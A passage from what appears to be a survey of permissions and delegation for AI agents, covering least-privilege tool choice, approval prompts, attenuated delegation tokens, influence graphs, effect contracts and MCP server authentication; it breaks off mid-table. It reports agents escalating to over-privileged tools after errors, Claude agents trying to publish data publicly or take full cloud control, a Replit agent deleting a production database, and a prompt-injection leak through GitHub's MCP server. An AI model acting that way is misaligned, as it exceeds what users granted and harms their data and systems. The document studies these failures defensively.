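Suppose the local plan would classify 96% of the transactions correctly and the hosted plan 99%. If the user requires 95%, both plans are accurate enough and the assistant should choose the local one. If the user requires 98%, no plan is both accurate enough and permitted. The assistant could then request the two permissions the hosted plan lacks, offer the less accurate report, or ask the user how much the accuracy matters. It should not upload the data just because only the hosted plan reaches 98%.

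A program that minimises permissions won't help if the assistant has already picked the hosted plan, because the program will keep all five permissions the plan needs and report no excess.

The choice is less clear when each plan needs something sensitive that the other doesn't. If the local analysis required the payroll file and the hosted one required sending only departmental totals, the company's policy would determine which was less intrusive. In such cases, Zhou and Zhang would have the agent present the alternatives with their trade-offs. An agent may also need to see what is available before it can compare plans, so they suggest authorising limited exploration first. For example, the assistant might be allowed to list dataset names but have to ask before opening a dataset outside the grant.

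### Which tools agents choose

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. Each scenario has six simulated tools. Any of them can finish the task alone, but three have higher privileges than the others. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, or it can write directly to the employee database and bypass the usual checks.

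The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors at first, such as a lost connection. They counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after one failure in 13 scenarios and after two in 35. The agents had access to all six tools, so checking only whether each call was permitted would have allowed all of these choices.

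In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description showing how powerful it was, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tested an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry failed tools before using stronger ones. The table gives results for three of the models, as percentages of scenarios. "Early" means the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and "safe" means it finished the task without using a powerful tool.

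| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-397B: early | Safe | GPT-5.2: early | Safe | Claude Sonnet 4.6: early | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 50.9 | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 52.4 | 1.1 | 14.7 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 39.5 | 1.5 | 68.9 | 0.7 | 30.0 |
| Both | 2.9 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 65.8 | 0.9 | 20.0 |

Labels alone halved Qwen3.5's early use of powerful tools but barely changed how often it finished safely. In a scenario about publishing an article, the agent without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which then worked.

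Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low safe-completion rates for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. It used little authority as a result, but left most of the tasks unfinished.

Parkinson and colleagues earlier proposed charging agents for extra authority and leasing it to them for short periods. This would work better if agents responded to visible costs, and the new study found that they do, but not enough to replace enforcement. The experiments are somewhat artificial, because a second call to an ordinary tool always succeeded, while a real service may stay down for hours. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested.

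Auto mode blocked two similar attempts by Claude agents in Anthropic's own work. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The other, which only needed to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

### How people answer prompts

Requests for approval are supposed to catch such choices, but people grant nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

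Even careful users can have a high approval rate, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed.

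The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If the user who received two bad messages a quarter to check caught them at the testers' rate, an average of 1.73 would get through. Removing the review would raise that to two, an increase of only 16%, compared with a fivefold increase for the user who caught 80%.

The experiment probably makes people look worse than they would be at work, because the testers had no stake in the code and nothing they approved could do damage. Anthropic was also evaluating a product it wanted customers to adopt. It found a difference in the same direction among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, where serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the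 two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about software design rather than security, but they suggest that users do read plans. A user could also see from a plan that one way of producing the report involves uploading data to another company.

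### More approvals or firmer limits

Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would and wouldn't accept, and no model can recover information the user never gave. A model that checks another model may also be misled by the same injected text. In their review of 21 agent products, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

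In April 2026, Wang and colleagues' review found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Auto mode does something very close to that, and in August Anthropic made it the default for most of Claude Code's individual and team subscribers. The review's argument about missing information still holds, because auto mode's checker also has no access to what the user left unsaid.

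Human review stopped the most serious action in AISI's tests when a maintainer rejected the malicious code. The maintainer had a single proposed change to judge and the authority to refuse it, a much better position than that of a user facing a permission prompt. A user who has already approved fifty routine commands that afternoon is less likely to notice a harmful one.

The alternative is to ask less often and restrict what the agent can reach. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of which would do harm. A user who performed like Anthropic's testers would stop one or two of the ten after answering 1,000 prompts. Limits that made two of the harmful actions impossible would stop at least as many without any prompts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database during development work because its sandbox gave it write access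 to production systems. Without that access, the agent could not have deleted the database even if a user had approved the deletion.

An automated reviewer such as auto mode isn't a firm limit of this kind. It catches a larger share of harmful actions but still makes mistakes. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it still missed 7% of them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

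Organisations seem to be giving up approvals faster than they are adding limits. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on the survey that Lagonsin described. In that survey, 70% of organisations let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control listed. Illumio, which published the survey, sells products that restrict access within networks, so it has an interest in these findings. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which over half said that their AI could act on its own and 87% saw a gap in approval and control.

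The evidence favours fewer approvals and firmer limits on what the agent can do, at least for routine work. Approvals are still worthwhile when an action is hard to undo, the user's wishes are unclear, or the agent needs a larger grant. The report assistant could read the approved records and analyse them locally without asking, then ask the user to confirm the final text of *S*. Its mail tool would accept only Alice's address, so copying Bob would require a separate decision by someone entitled to add him.

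Firm limits are harder to set than they look in this example. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes". Starting with a narrow grant avoids having to restrict the agent later, but the agent will fail more often at first, and every failure gives someone a reason to widen the grant. If the added permissions don't expire when the task ends, the grant will end up about as broad as the one it replaced.

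## How authority passes from one agent to another

When the report assistant asks the reviewing agent to check its draft, it has to pass on some authority, or the reviewer couldn't open the draft. Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on less authority than it holds but never more. Wei and Xiong define it using the parts of a grant. Suppose a grant permits the effects *C*, with obligations *O*, constraints *X* and conditions of validity Δ. A grant derived from it, with parts *C*′, *O*′, *X*′ and Δ′, is an attenuation if

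*C*′ ⊆ *C*, *O* ⊆ *O*′, *X* ⊆ *X*′ and Δ′ ⇒ Δ

The new grant can allow only effects that the old one allows, and it must keep all of the old one's obligations and constraints, though it can add more. Because the constraints carry over, the new grant is valid only while the old one is, so an agent whose own grant expires at 17:00 can't issue one that lasts until midnight.

In the report workflow, authority could narrow like this:

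| Holder | What it may do | Obligations | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Read 200 folders and send mail to partners | Company policy | When the user leaves |
| Report assistant | Read the ledger, the sales table and the draft, and send *S* to Alice | Also: get a review before sending | 17:00 |
| Reviewing agent | Read the sales table and the draft | Also: log every record it opens | 15:00 |
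| Document tool | Read the sales table | Also: return only the rows requested | After one call |

Each row permits less than the row above and adds an obligation. If the reviewer wants to check a figure against the ledger, the assistant can allow this because it may read the ledger itself. But if the reviewer wants the payroll file, the request has to go back to the user because the assistant has no permission to read that file. Wei and Xiong prove that no chain built this way can permit an effect outside the original grant.

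This rule limits only the authority that passes along the chain. If the reviewing agent also has its own account that can open payroll, the narrow grant doesn't remove that access. The document store would have to check the request against the grant and ignore the account's permissions.

It can also be hard to tell which of two permissions is narrower. "Read departmental totals" sounds narrower than "read the sales table", but the totals might include payroll, which isn't in the sales table. Wei and Xiong think the necessary cryptography already exists but agents lack a shared vocabulary for the authority they pass on.

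The purpose of a task can also be lost when one agent delegates to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that summarises the user's request and passes part of it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The tool can confirm that the credential is genuine, but it can't connect the call to anything the user asked for. Several proposals would fix this by keeping a record of the whole chain of delegation, narrowing authority at each step and tying it to a particular task. The paper describes this approach as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

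### Restrictions that a holder can't remove

A credential can enforce attenuation if its holder can add restrictions to it but not remove them. Macaroons, a type of token about a decade old, do this with a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The document store issues a token with a signature *s*₀, which it calculates from a secret key. Before passing the token on, the assistant adds two restrictions and calculates a new signature for each:

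*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "sales table only")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "expires at 15:00")

The delegating agent gives the reviewer both restrictions and the signature *s*₂, but keeps the earlier signatures, *s*₀ and *s*₁. The reviewer can add another restriction in the same way. To remove the expiry time it would need *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. When the reviewer presents the token, the store repeats the calculation from its secret key, using the restrictions on the token. If someone has deleted or changed a restriction, the signatures won't match. If they match, the store checks the request against every restriction.

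Adding a restriction can never widen access. If the reviewer added "ledger only" to this token, the token would open nothing, because no file is both the ledger and the sales table.

Only a service with the secret key can verify a macaroon, which is awkward when a chain crosses several companies. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity and delegation, instead uses tokens with public-key signatures, which any service can verify. Each step adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a four-step chain takes about 1.5 kilobytes. In a test with several agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attacks in its designers' tests.

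Proposals differ in how the receiving service checks that authority has narrowed. AIP puts rules in the token and evaluates them again at every step. *InterSAGE* (2026), a rival protocol, signs a fixed set of permissions into an agent's credential when the credential is issued. Verifying a later delegation then takes only a set intersection and a signature check. This is simpler, but the permissions have to be listed individually instead of described by a rule.

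Whichever method a service uses, it has to check the whole chain. Suppose the assistant's authority lasts one hour, but it improperly gives the reviewer a 24-hour credential, and the reviewer then gives a tool a 12-hour credential. The last step looks correct because 12 hours is less than 24, but the tool's authority lasts 11 hours longer than the assistant's. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, therefore requires the service to check every link and reject the entire chain if any link widens the scope, loosens a condition or extends the expiry.

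Some of these checks now exist for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different vendors find each other and hand over tasks. An A2A agent can present a signed card that shows who it claims to be, but the card doesn't limit the authority that another agent passes to it. cA2A, a scheme by Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique, adds such limits. According to Wei and Xiong's account of the technical report, its developers tested attenuation, the rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than it holds, on 5,400 generated delegation chains. The scheme rejected attempts to reuse a link within a chain and to splice links from different chains. Verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per step in the developers' environment, so a chain of ten agents would add roughly two milliseconds.

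*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested a different prototype on a synthetic four-party workflow. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attack scenarios. These results suggest that concerns about speed don't justify skipping the checks. But generated chains and a fixed workflow are much simpler than real delegation between companies, and the four-party test did not cover agents that discover each other as they work or a credential presented twice at the same moment.

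### One purchase becomes two

Simultaneous use of delegated authority is a problem even without an attacker. Suppose a user lets an agent buy one laptop, and the agent permits two other agents, which search different shops, to buy one laptop each. Both delegations satisfy attenuation, because neither alone grants more than the first agent was allowed, but the user may end up with two laptops.

If the limit is *L* and the delegates receive *a* and *b*, attenuation requires only that *a* ≤ *L* and *b* ≤ *L*. Respecting the shared limit requires

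*a* + *b* ≤ *L*

The coordinating agent could divide the allowance in advance, giving A one purchase and B none. That works without further communication, but if A's shop is out of stock, B can't buy the laptop either. If the coordinating agent instead split a £900 budget equally, neither agent could buy an £800 laptop.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that agents instead reserve part of a shared allowance before they spend it. It isn't enough for each agent to look up what is left and then buy:

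| Step | Look up, then buy | Reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sees that one purchase remains | A reserves the purchase, leaving none |
| 2 | B sees that one purchase remains | B tries to reserve one and the record refuses |
| 3 | A buys a laptop | A buys a laptop |
| 4 | B buys a laptop | B stops |

In the middle column, both agents read a correct record before either has changed it. The method in the right-hand column avoids this by combining the check and the change into one operation, "subtract one if at least one remains", which no other request can interrupt. If A's shop turns out to have no stock, A releases the reservation and B can try again.

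All the agents then depend on one record. Wei and Xiong's model requires the record to refuse new reservations when it can't guarantee a correct answer, so an outage would stop every purchase. That seems right for buying laptops, but a hospital ordering urgent supplies might want a person who could approve an order another way.

#### Retries

Suppose A sends its order and the connection times out. The shop may have received the order even though its reply didn't reach A. If A sends the order again, it could buy a second laptop with the same reservation.

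Online services can already prevent duplicate orders by having the buyer attach the same identifier to every attempt, so that the shop can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This works well for ordinary software, which retries by sending the same request. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may react to a timeout by making a new plan. It might choose a different model of laptop, split the order in two or go to another shop. The second shop would have no record of the identifier and so no reason to refuse the order.

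The reservation can prevent this if it covers the decision to buy one laptop rather than a particular order. A's timed-out order still holds the only reservation, so an order to another shop would need a second reservation, and none is left. The software that keeps the record must hold the reservation until it learns what happened to the original order. Releasing it after the timeout would mean assuming that the order had failed.

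#### Revocation

The user might also change their mind while the order is outstanding. What revoking the grant achieves depends on how far the order has got:

| State of the order | Effect of revoking the grant | What should happen to the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | Stops the purchase | Release it |
| Sent, with no reply yet | Stops further orders, but the shop must agree to cancel this one | Keep it until the shop answers |
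| Timed out, outcome unknown | Stops a retry, but the laptop may already be on its way | Keep it until the shop confirms the outcome |
| Completed | Stops further orders | Record it as spent |

In the third row, somebody has to look up the order to learn whether it went through, because a shop that recognises duplicates can ignore a repeated order without reporting what happened to the first. If revocation also cuts off the agent's access to the shop account, the agent can no longer find out what it bought. The user or the harness should therefore keep permission to look up existing orders after the agent loses permission to place new ones.

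Revocation is also complicated when several people use the same agent. If the user and Priya have each authorised the reviewing agent and the user withdraws, disabling the agent would interrupt Priya's work. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that revokes individual links in the record of who delegated to whom and keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent chain of authorisation to it remains valid.

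### Adding delegation to existing permissions

A company that wants to apply such rules usually already has years of staff permissions in place. In June 2026, Ibrahim and Li published a method for adding agents to those permissions without rewriting them. It applies to relationship-based access control, in which permissions follow from recorded facts about how people and resources are connected. For example, a user can view the ledger if the user belongs to the finance group, that group can view the quarterly folder, and the ledger is in that folder. Google's Zanzibar system works this way, as does OpenFGA, the open-source program Ibrahim and Li used.

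Their method adds agents, sessions and scopes to the record. Here, a scope is an area of the organisation, such as the finance department, and each of an agent's sessions belongs to one. The method then extends each permission rule. For viewing a folder, the new rule is

may view = may view under the old rule, or (has a session in the folder's scope and has a delegation from someone who may view under the old rule)

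Delegation can be direct or pass through other agents, and each step can have conditions such as an expiry time. For example, a user might delegate to a report assistant for an hour, and the assistant might delegate to a reviewing agent that has a session in the finance scope.

| Situation | User may view the folder | Valid chain to the reviewer | Reviewer has a session in scope | Reviewer may view the folder |
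|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user moves to another department | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user's delegation expires | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The reviewer's session ends | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The system uses current facts to decide whether to allow each request, so nobody has to find and cancel old tokens when the user changes jobs.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the new rules do not change the permissions of existing staff. They also prove that an agent gets access to something only if a person has that access under the old rules, a valid chain of delegation runs from that person to the agent, and the agent has a suitable session.

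These guarantees are useful but weaker than they first appear. The proof requires *some* person with access, but the agent may be serving someone else. If Priya can open the payroll folder and Tom can't, and both have delegated to the same agent, the agent can use Priya's delegation to open the folder while working for Tom. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, which a company could avoid by giving the agent a separate identity for each user.

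The rules don't guarantee attenuation either. They check the session of the agent making the request but not those of the agents before it in the chain. Suppose the assistant's session covers only the sales scope, while the reviewer's covers the whole company. The reviewer can then open a finance folder that the user can open but the assistant can't, unless a condition on the delegation prevents it. Ibrahim and Li leave it to each organisation to decide what counts as a narrower scope, and list a formal treatment of this as future work.

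To measure the overhead, the researchers generated artificial permission records modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest set had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded facts. Each run had 1,000 operations. In runs with agents, a fifth of these were updates, such as new delegations, while runs without agents only checked permissions.

| Measure | Result with agents included |
|---|---|
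| Median time for a check | Under 7 milliseconds in every case, at most 1.32 times the time without agents |
| Mean time for a check | Up to 2.20 times the time without agents |
| Median time for an update | 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds |
| Memory | 0.95 to 1.20 times the amount without agents |

The mean rose much more than the median because a minority of checks in the larger records became very slow. Seven milliseconds is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its language model, but a company should look at its slowest checks before it relies on the median. The tests ran on a laptop with OpenFGA's default settings, so a tuned server would probably be faster.

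### Agents that can influence other agents

An agent can also get another agent to do something without delegating to it. If the reviewing agent bases its decision on a file that the report assistant can edit, the assistant can affect the decision by changing the file. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (July 2026), Parisel therefore argues that an agent's reach should include the actions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Parisel represents this as an influence graph, where each node is an agent and an arrow from one agent to another means the first may be able to influence the second.

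The graph has an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if both of these hold:

- *U* can write to something that *V* reads, or the two can message each other;
- the influence potential from *U* to *V* is at least a threshold, θ.

Parisel assumes that messages between agents carry influence both ways, even when one agent only assigns tasks, because the other's replies may contain injected instructions.

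The influence potential measures how far apart in the organisation the two agents' permissions lie. For a shared file or queue, it is the greatest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. For messages, it takes all the actions of both agents into account. The distance between two different resources is

*d* = *m* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

where *D* is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both, counting the whole organisation as 0. The weight *m* runs from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. Distance falls by a factor of four with each level, so two sensitive files in the same team are close together, while a finance file and an engineering file are far apart.

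In one of Parisel's examples, a requesting agent seeks access to a restricted release file in the finance department and writes its case to a review queue. A deciding agent reads that queue and writes its answer to a decision queue, and approval unlocks the file. The requesting agent can also write a market-risk report in finance, and the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in engineering. Finance and engineering both belong to the operations division, at depth 1. The policy owner sets θ to 0.21875.

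| Direction | What connects them | A pair at the greatest distance | Influence potential | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting agent to deciding agent | Review queue | Market-risk report and deployment policy | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 | Yes |
| Deciding agent to requesting agent | Decision queue | Decision queue and release file | 1.75 × 1/128 ≈ 0.014 | No |

The deciding agent controls whether the requesting agent can read the release file but can't read the file itself, so a review of who has access to the file could easily overlook it. The security team therefore keeps a separate record of which approvals unlock which resources. The analysis then flags the pair because the requesting agent can influence the agent that decides on its request. Parisel classes this as a form of collusion, but it can happen without either agent intending it. For example, a badly written case in the review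 queue could lead to the wrong approval.

The analysis also detects the opposite arrangement, in which an approving agent can influence the agent whose access it unlocks. Separate limits cap how far each agent's reach may extend, including the actions of agents it can influence. Both agents in the example are within the limit, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

An arrow shows exposure, but it doesn't prove that anything has flowed or could flow along it. In the example, the review queue is the only thing that the requesting agent can write to and the deciding agent can read. The arrow is there because of the distance between the market-risk report and the deployment policy, but nothing suggests that the report affects the policy. The model also leaves out time, so it may include a path that a workflow would never allow to run from start to finish.

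The sensitivity weights and the threshold are policy choices, and the result can depend on them in odd ways. Suppose the security team removes the deciding agent's access to the deployment policy, which it doesn't need for approvals. The greatest remaining distance is between the market-risk report and the review queue, both in finance at depth 2, so the influence potential falls to 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. The arrow and its warning disappear, even though the requesting agent still writes the case and the deciding agent still approves it.

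Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would restore the warning, but it would also add arrows between other agents in the same department. Direct messages can make the graph very crowded. If 50 agents can message one coordinator and every connection exceeds the threshold, each agent's reach includes the actions of all the others. Parisel doesn't test the method on a real organisation, so it is unclear how many of its warnings would be worth investigating.

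For approvals, a team could avoid using the threshold by listing every agent that can write to something an approving agent reads. In the example, that list would include the requesting agent whatever the weights were. The team could then restrict the approving agent to evidence that the requesting agent can't edit, or have a person decide.

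## How restrictions are lost between policy, credential and tool

A restriction usually passes through several systems before it reaches the one that acts, and each system records it differently. Suppose the user permits the report assistant to send the summary *S* to Alice, but the assistant addresses the message to Bob by mistake.

| Component | What it works from | What it does | Correct by its own rules? |
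|---|---|---|---|
| Policy system | The user's grant | Records "send *S* to Alice" | Yes, the record matches the grant |
| Credential issuer | The policy | Issues a token that may send mail | Yes, the task requires sending mail |
| Mail service | The token | Delivers *S* to Bob | Yes, the token is genuine and covers sending |

In this example from Zhou and Zhang, the restriction is lost when the issuer turns the policy into a token. The issuer's list of scopes has an entry for sending mail but no way to specify a recipient or a file. The token therefore omits the restriction, and the mail service can't recover it, however strictly it checks the token.

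Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because sending *S* to Alice succeeds whether or not the restriction has survived. Testers also have to try sending *S* to Bob and check that the attempt is refused.

The mail service could check the recipient and content itself if the token carried those limits and the service understood them. Otherwise, a gateway could apply the policy before the message reaches the service. The mail provider wouldn't have to change anything, but the gateway only works if the assistant can't use the token to bypass it. Zhou and Zhang also want the system to show users these limits when they approve a policy and to record the approved version, so that later checks enforce that version.

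### The preservation condition

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | The approved policy | "Send *S* to Alice" |
| *M*(*P*) | The credentials and checks that implement the policy | A token that may send mail, and the service's check of that token |
| *E*(*M*(*P*)) | Every effect those controls allow | Delivery of any file to any address |
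| α | A translation of technical events into the policy's terms | "Attachment 7 sent to Bob's address" becomes "*S* goes to Bob" |
| ⟦*P*⟧ | Every effect the policy allows | "*S* goes to Alice" |
| ⊆ | Everything on the left must also be on the right | "*S* goes to Bob" is only on the left, so the condition fails |

Suppose the assistant can attach any one of ten files and write to any one of 50 addresses. The policy allows only one of the 500 possible combinations of file and recipient.

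| What the controls check | Combinations allowed | Outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The token only | 500 | 499 |
| The token and the recipient | 10 | 9 |
| The token and the content | 50 | 49 |
| The token, the recipient and the content | 1 | 0 |

Only the controls in the last row satisfy the condition. A mail service that refused every message would also satisfy it, because the condition rules out excess authority but doesn't require that the agent can do its job.

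The translation α can also be wrong. If it treats a mailing list as Alice's personal address, the calculation will find no problem, and everyone on the list will receive *S*. Zhou and Zhang say that software can check the condition mechanically if:

- the policy and the descriptions of the tools use a formal language in which a program can always reach an answer, such as rules over fixed lists of files and recipients;
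- α never leaves out a resource or recipient that a call might reach, even if it sometimes includes too many;
- the agent has no way around the checks.

A policy of sending only what a partner would reasonably expect fails the first requirement. A tool that runs arbitrary scripts makes the second hard to meet, because the file a script opens can be determined while the script is running. An unrestricted internet connection violates the third, since the assistant could upload *S* to a website. Testing such systems may still find faults but can't prove there are none.

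A limit such as "send *S* once" can still be checked, but ⟦*P*⟧ then has to contain whole histories of actions, and the enforcement point has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

Some existing systems provide parts of α. AC4A relies on each application to supply functions that work out which permissions a call needs. ceLLMate, which restricts agents in web browsers, links actions such as making a purchase to the web requests that carry them out. Wei and Xiong prove that a chain of checks loses no restriction if every translation preserves meaning, but somebody still has to build such translations.

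The condition also takes the policy as given, so it can't catch a policy that was wrong from the start, like the limits on vendor and amount in the invoice example.

### A token for one repository

Sometimes the issuer can't preserve a restriction because the credential has no way to express it. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the broad "repo" scope includes reading and writing code, managing collaborators and changing some of an organisation's team memberships. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* says that these applications can't get read-only access to source code, and that they request access to public or private repositories across the user's whole account. An issuer limited to these scopes can't create a credential that only allows reading the issues in repository A.

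The coding assistant in the example from Parkinson and colleagues had a token with this scope. If its user can reach 50 repositories and all of its tools, including the 16 that can write, work in each one, the excess is much larger than the number of tools suggests:

| | Tools | Repositories | Tool and repository pairs | Pairs that can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
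| What the broad token allows | About 40 | 50 | About 2,000 | About 800 |

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) first reported the leak of private repositories that Parkinson and colleagues cite. The researchers demonstrated the leak on repositories set up for the purpose. GitHub's tool server had only done what the token allowed, and the researchers didn't blame its code.

GitHub (2022) had already introduced fine-grained tokens with more than 50 separate permissions, and users can limit each token to particular repositories. With a token that could only read issues in repository A, the model might still have followed the malicious instruction, but it could not have opened private repositories or published their contents.

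The same token gets in the way as soon as the user asks for something else:

| Request | Access needed | Result with a token that only reads A's issues |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise A's open issues | Read A's issues | Works |
| Fix A's failing build | Read and write A's code | Refused |
| Make the same fix in B | Read and write B's code | Refused |

The user can make a new token for each request, which is tedious, or one token that covers all three. A single token lets the agent change code in both repositories while it is only supposed to be summarising issues. Invariant Labs also complained that token permissions are often too rigid for agents, although it was promoting its own product for applying rules while an agent runs.

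Software could issue the tokens instead. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a GitHub App, a type of integration, can already obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. A program could request one at the start of each task, but it would have to estimate what access the task needs and could request too little or too much. After a five-minute task, the token would also remain usable for another 55 minutes unless something revoked it or controlled its use.

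### Effect contracts

An enforcement point can't apply a restriction on recipients or spending if it has only the tool's name. An effect contract states what a particular tool call can read, disclose, change or spend, and who would receive any data. Zhou and Zhang propose these contracts as a research direction, and Wei and Xiong build them into their formal model.

| Call | Reads | Discloses | Changes | Spends |
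|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send *S* to Alice | *S* | *S* to Alice | Adds a copy to the sent folder | Nothing |
| Fetch a web page | The page | The requested address to the site's operator | Nothing | Nothing |
| Order a laptop | The price and stock level | The delivery address to the shop | Creates an order | £800 |

An agent can disclose confidential text by including it in the web address of a page it fetches. A contract that listed fetching only as a read would omit that disclosure.

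Let κ(*c*) be the contract for a call *c*, and let *C* be the effects that the grant permits. The contract must cover everything the call actually does:

Effects(*c*) ⊆ κ(*c*)

The enforcement point allows the call only if

κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*

If both hold, everything the call does is within the grant. The contract has to account for the call's arguments, because sending *S* to Alice and sending *S* to Bob use the same tool but have different effects. If the mail service can't certify the effects of particular arguments, Wei and Xiong fall back on a contract for the whole tool. That contract would include disclosure to anyone, so the enforcement point would refuse even the message to Alice.

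| Contract for sending *S* to Alice | What the tool actually does | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses *S* to Alice | Sends *S* to Alice | Allow | The permitted message goes out |
| May disclose any file to anyone | Sends *S* to Alice | Refuse | A permitted message is blocked |
| Discloses *S* to Alice | Also sends *S* to an outside company for virus scanning | Allow | *S* reaches a company that the user never approved |
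| No contract | Unknown | Refuse | The tool is unusable until somebody describes it |

Users notice an over-broad contract because it blocks their work. An incomplete contract causes no refusal or error message, so it may go unnoticed for months. An administrator who responds only to complaints will therefore tend to narrow contracts, including some that were broad for good reason.

A contract that was correct when written can later become incomplete. The next version of the mail tool might start using the outside scanning company while keeping the same name and accepting the same arguments, so the agent's calls would look the same as before. Zhou and Zhang would have the system reassess whether the existing grant covers the new behaviour.

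Wei and Xiong tie each signed contract to a version of the tool and compare contracts when the version changes. If a tool produces an effect that its contract omits, they would withdraw the contract instead of only blocking that call. But a signature showing who issued a contract doesn't prove that the contract is accurate, and the operator of a remote tool could change its code without announcing a new version. For tools whose code outsiders can't inspect, Wei and Xiong expect contracts to come partly from documentation and observed behaviour, which can miss rare effects. They haven't tested their model in a working deployment.

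An organisation that runs the mail tool itself has a stronger option, which is to block the tool from connecting to anything except the mail server. An undeclared transfer to the scanning company will then fail. The organisation can't do this with a tool that runs on somebody else's computers.

### A survey of live tool servers

Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and has since become the common standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the protocol's development kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month. An MCP server offers tools, and a client inside the agent's software calls them. Some servers run on the user's machine, while others are remote services that any client on the internet can try to reach.

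Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the survey's Zhou and Zhang, studied how remote servers control access in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 live servers by sending each candidate the protocol's opening message.

| How the server authenticates clients | Servers | Share |
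|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server without authentication has no credential that could carry a user's restrictions, so anyone who finds it can call its tools. An operator may want this for a public weather service. The researchers examined a random selection of these servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was an internal customer database that exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

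The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one authentication flaw in each. In a normal OAuth sign-in, the user approves access on a web page, and the authorisation server sends a one-time code to the client's return address. The client exchanges the code for a token. A protection called PKCE makes the client prove it started the sign-in, so that someone who steals the code can't use it.

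| Flaw | Servers | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
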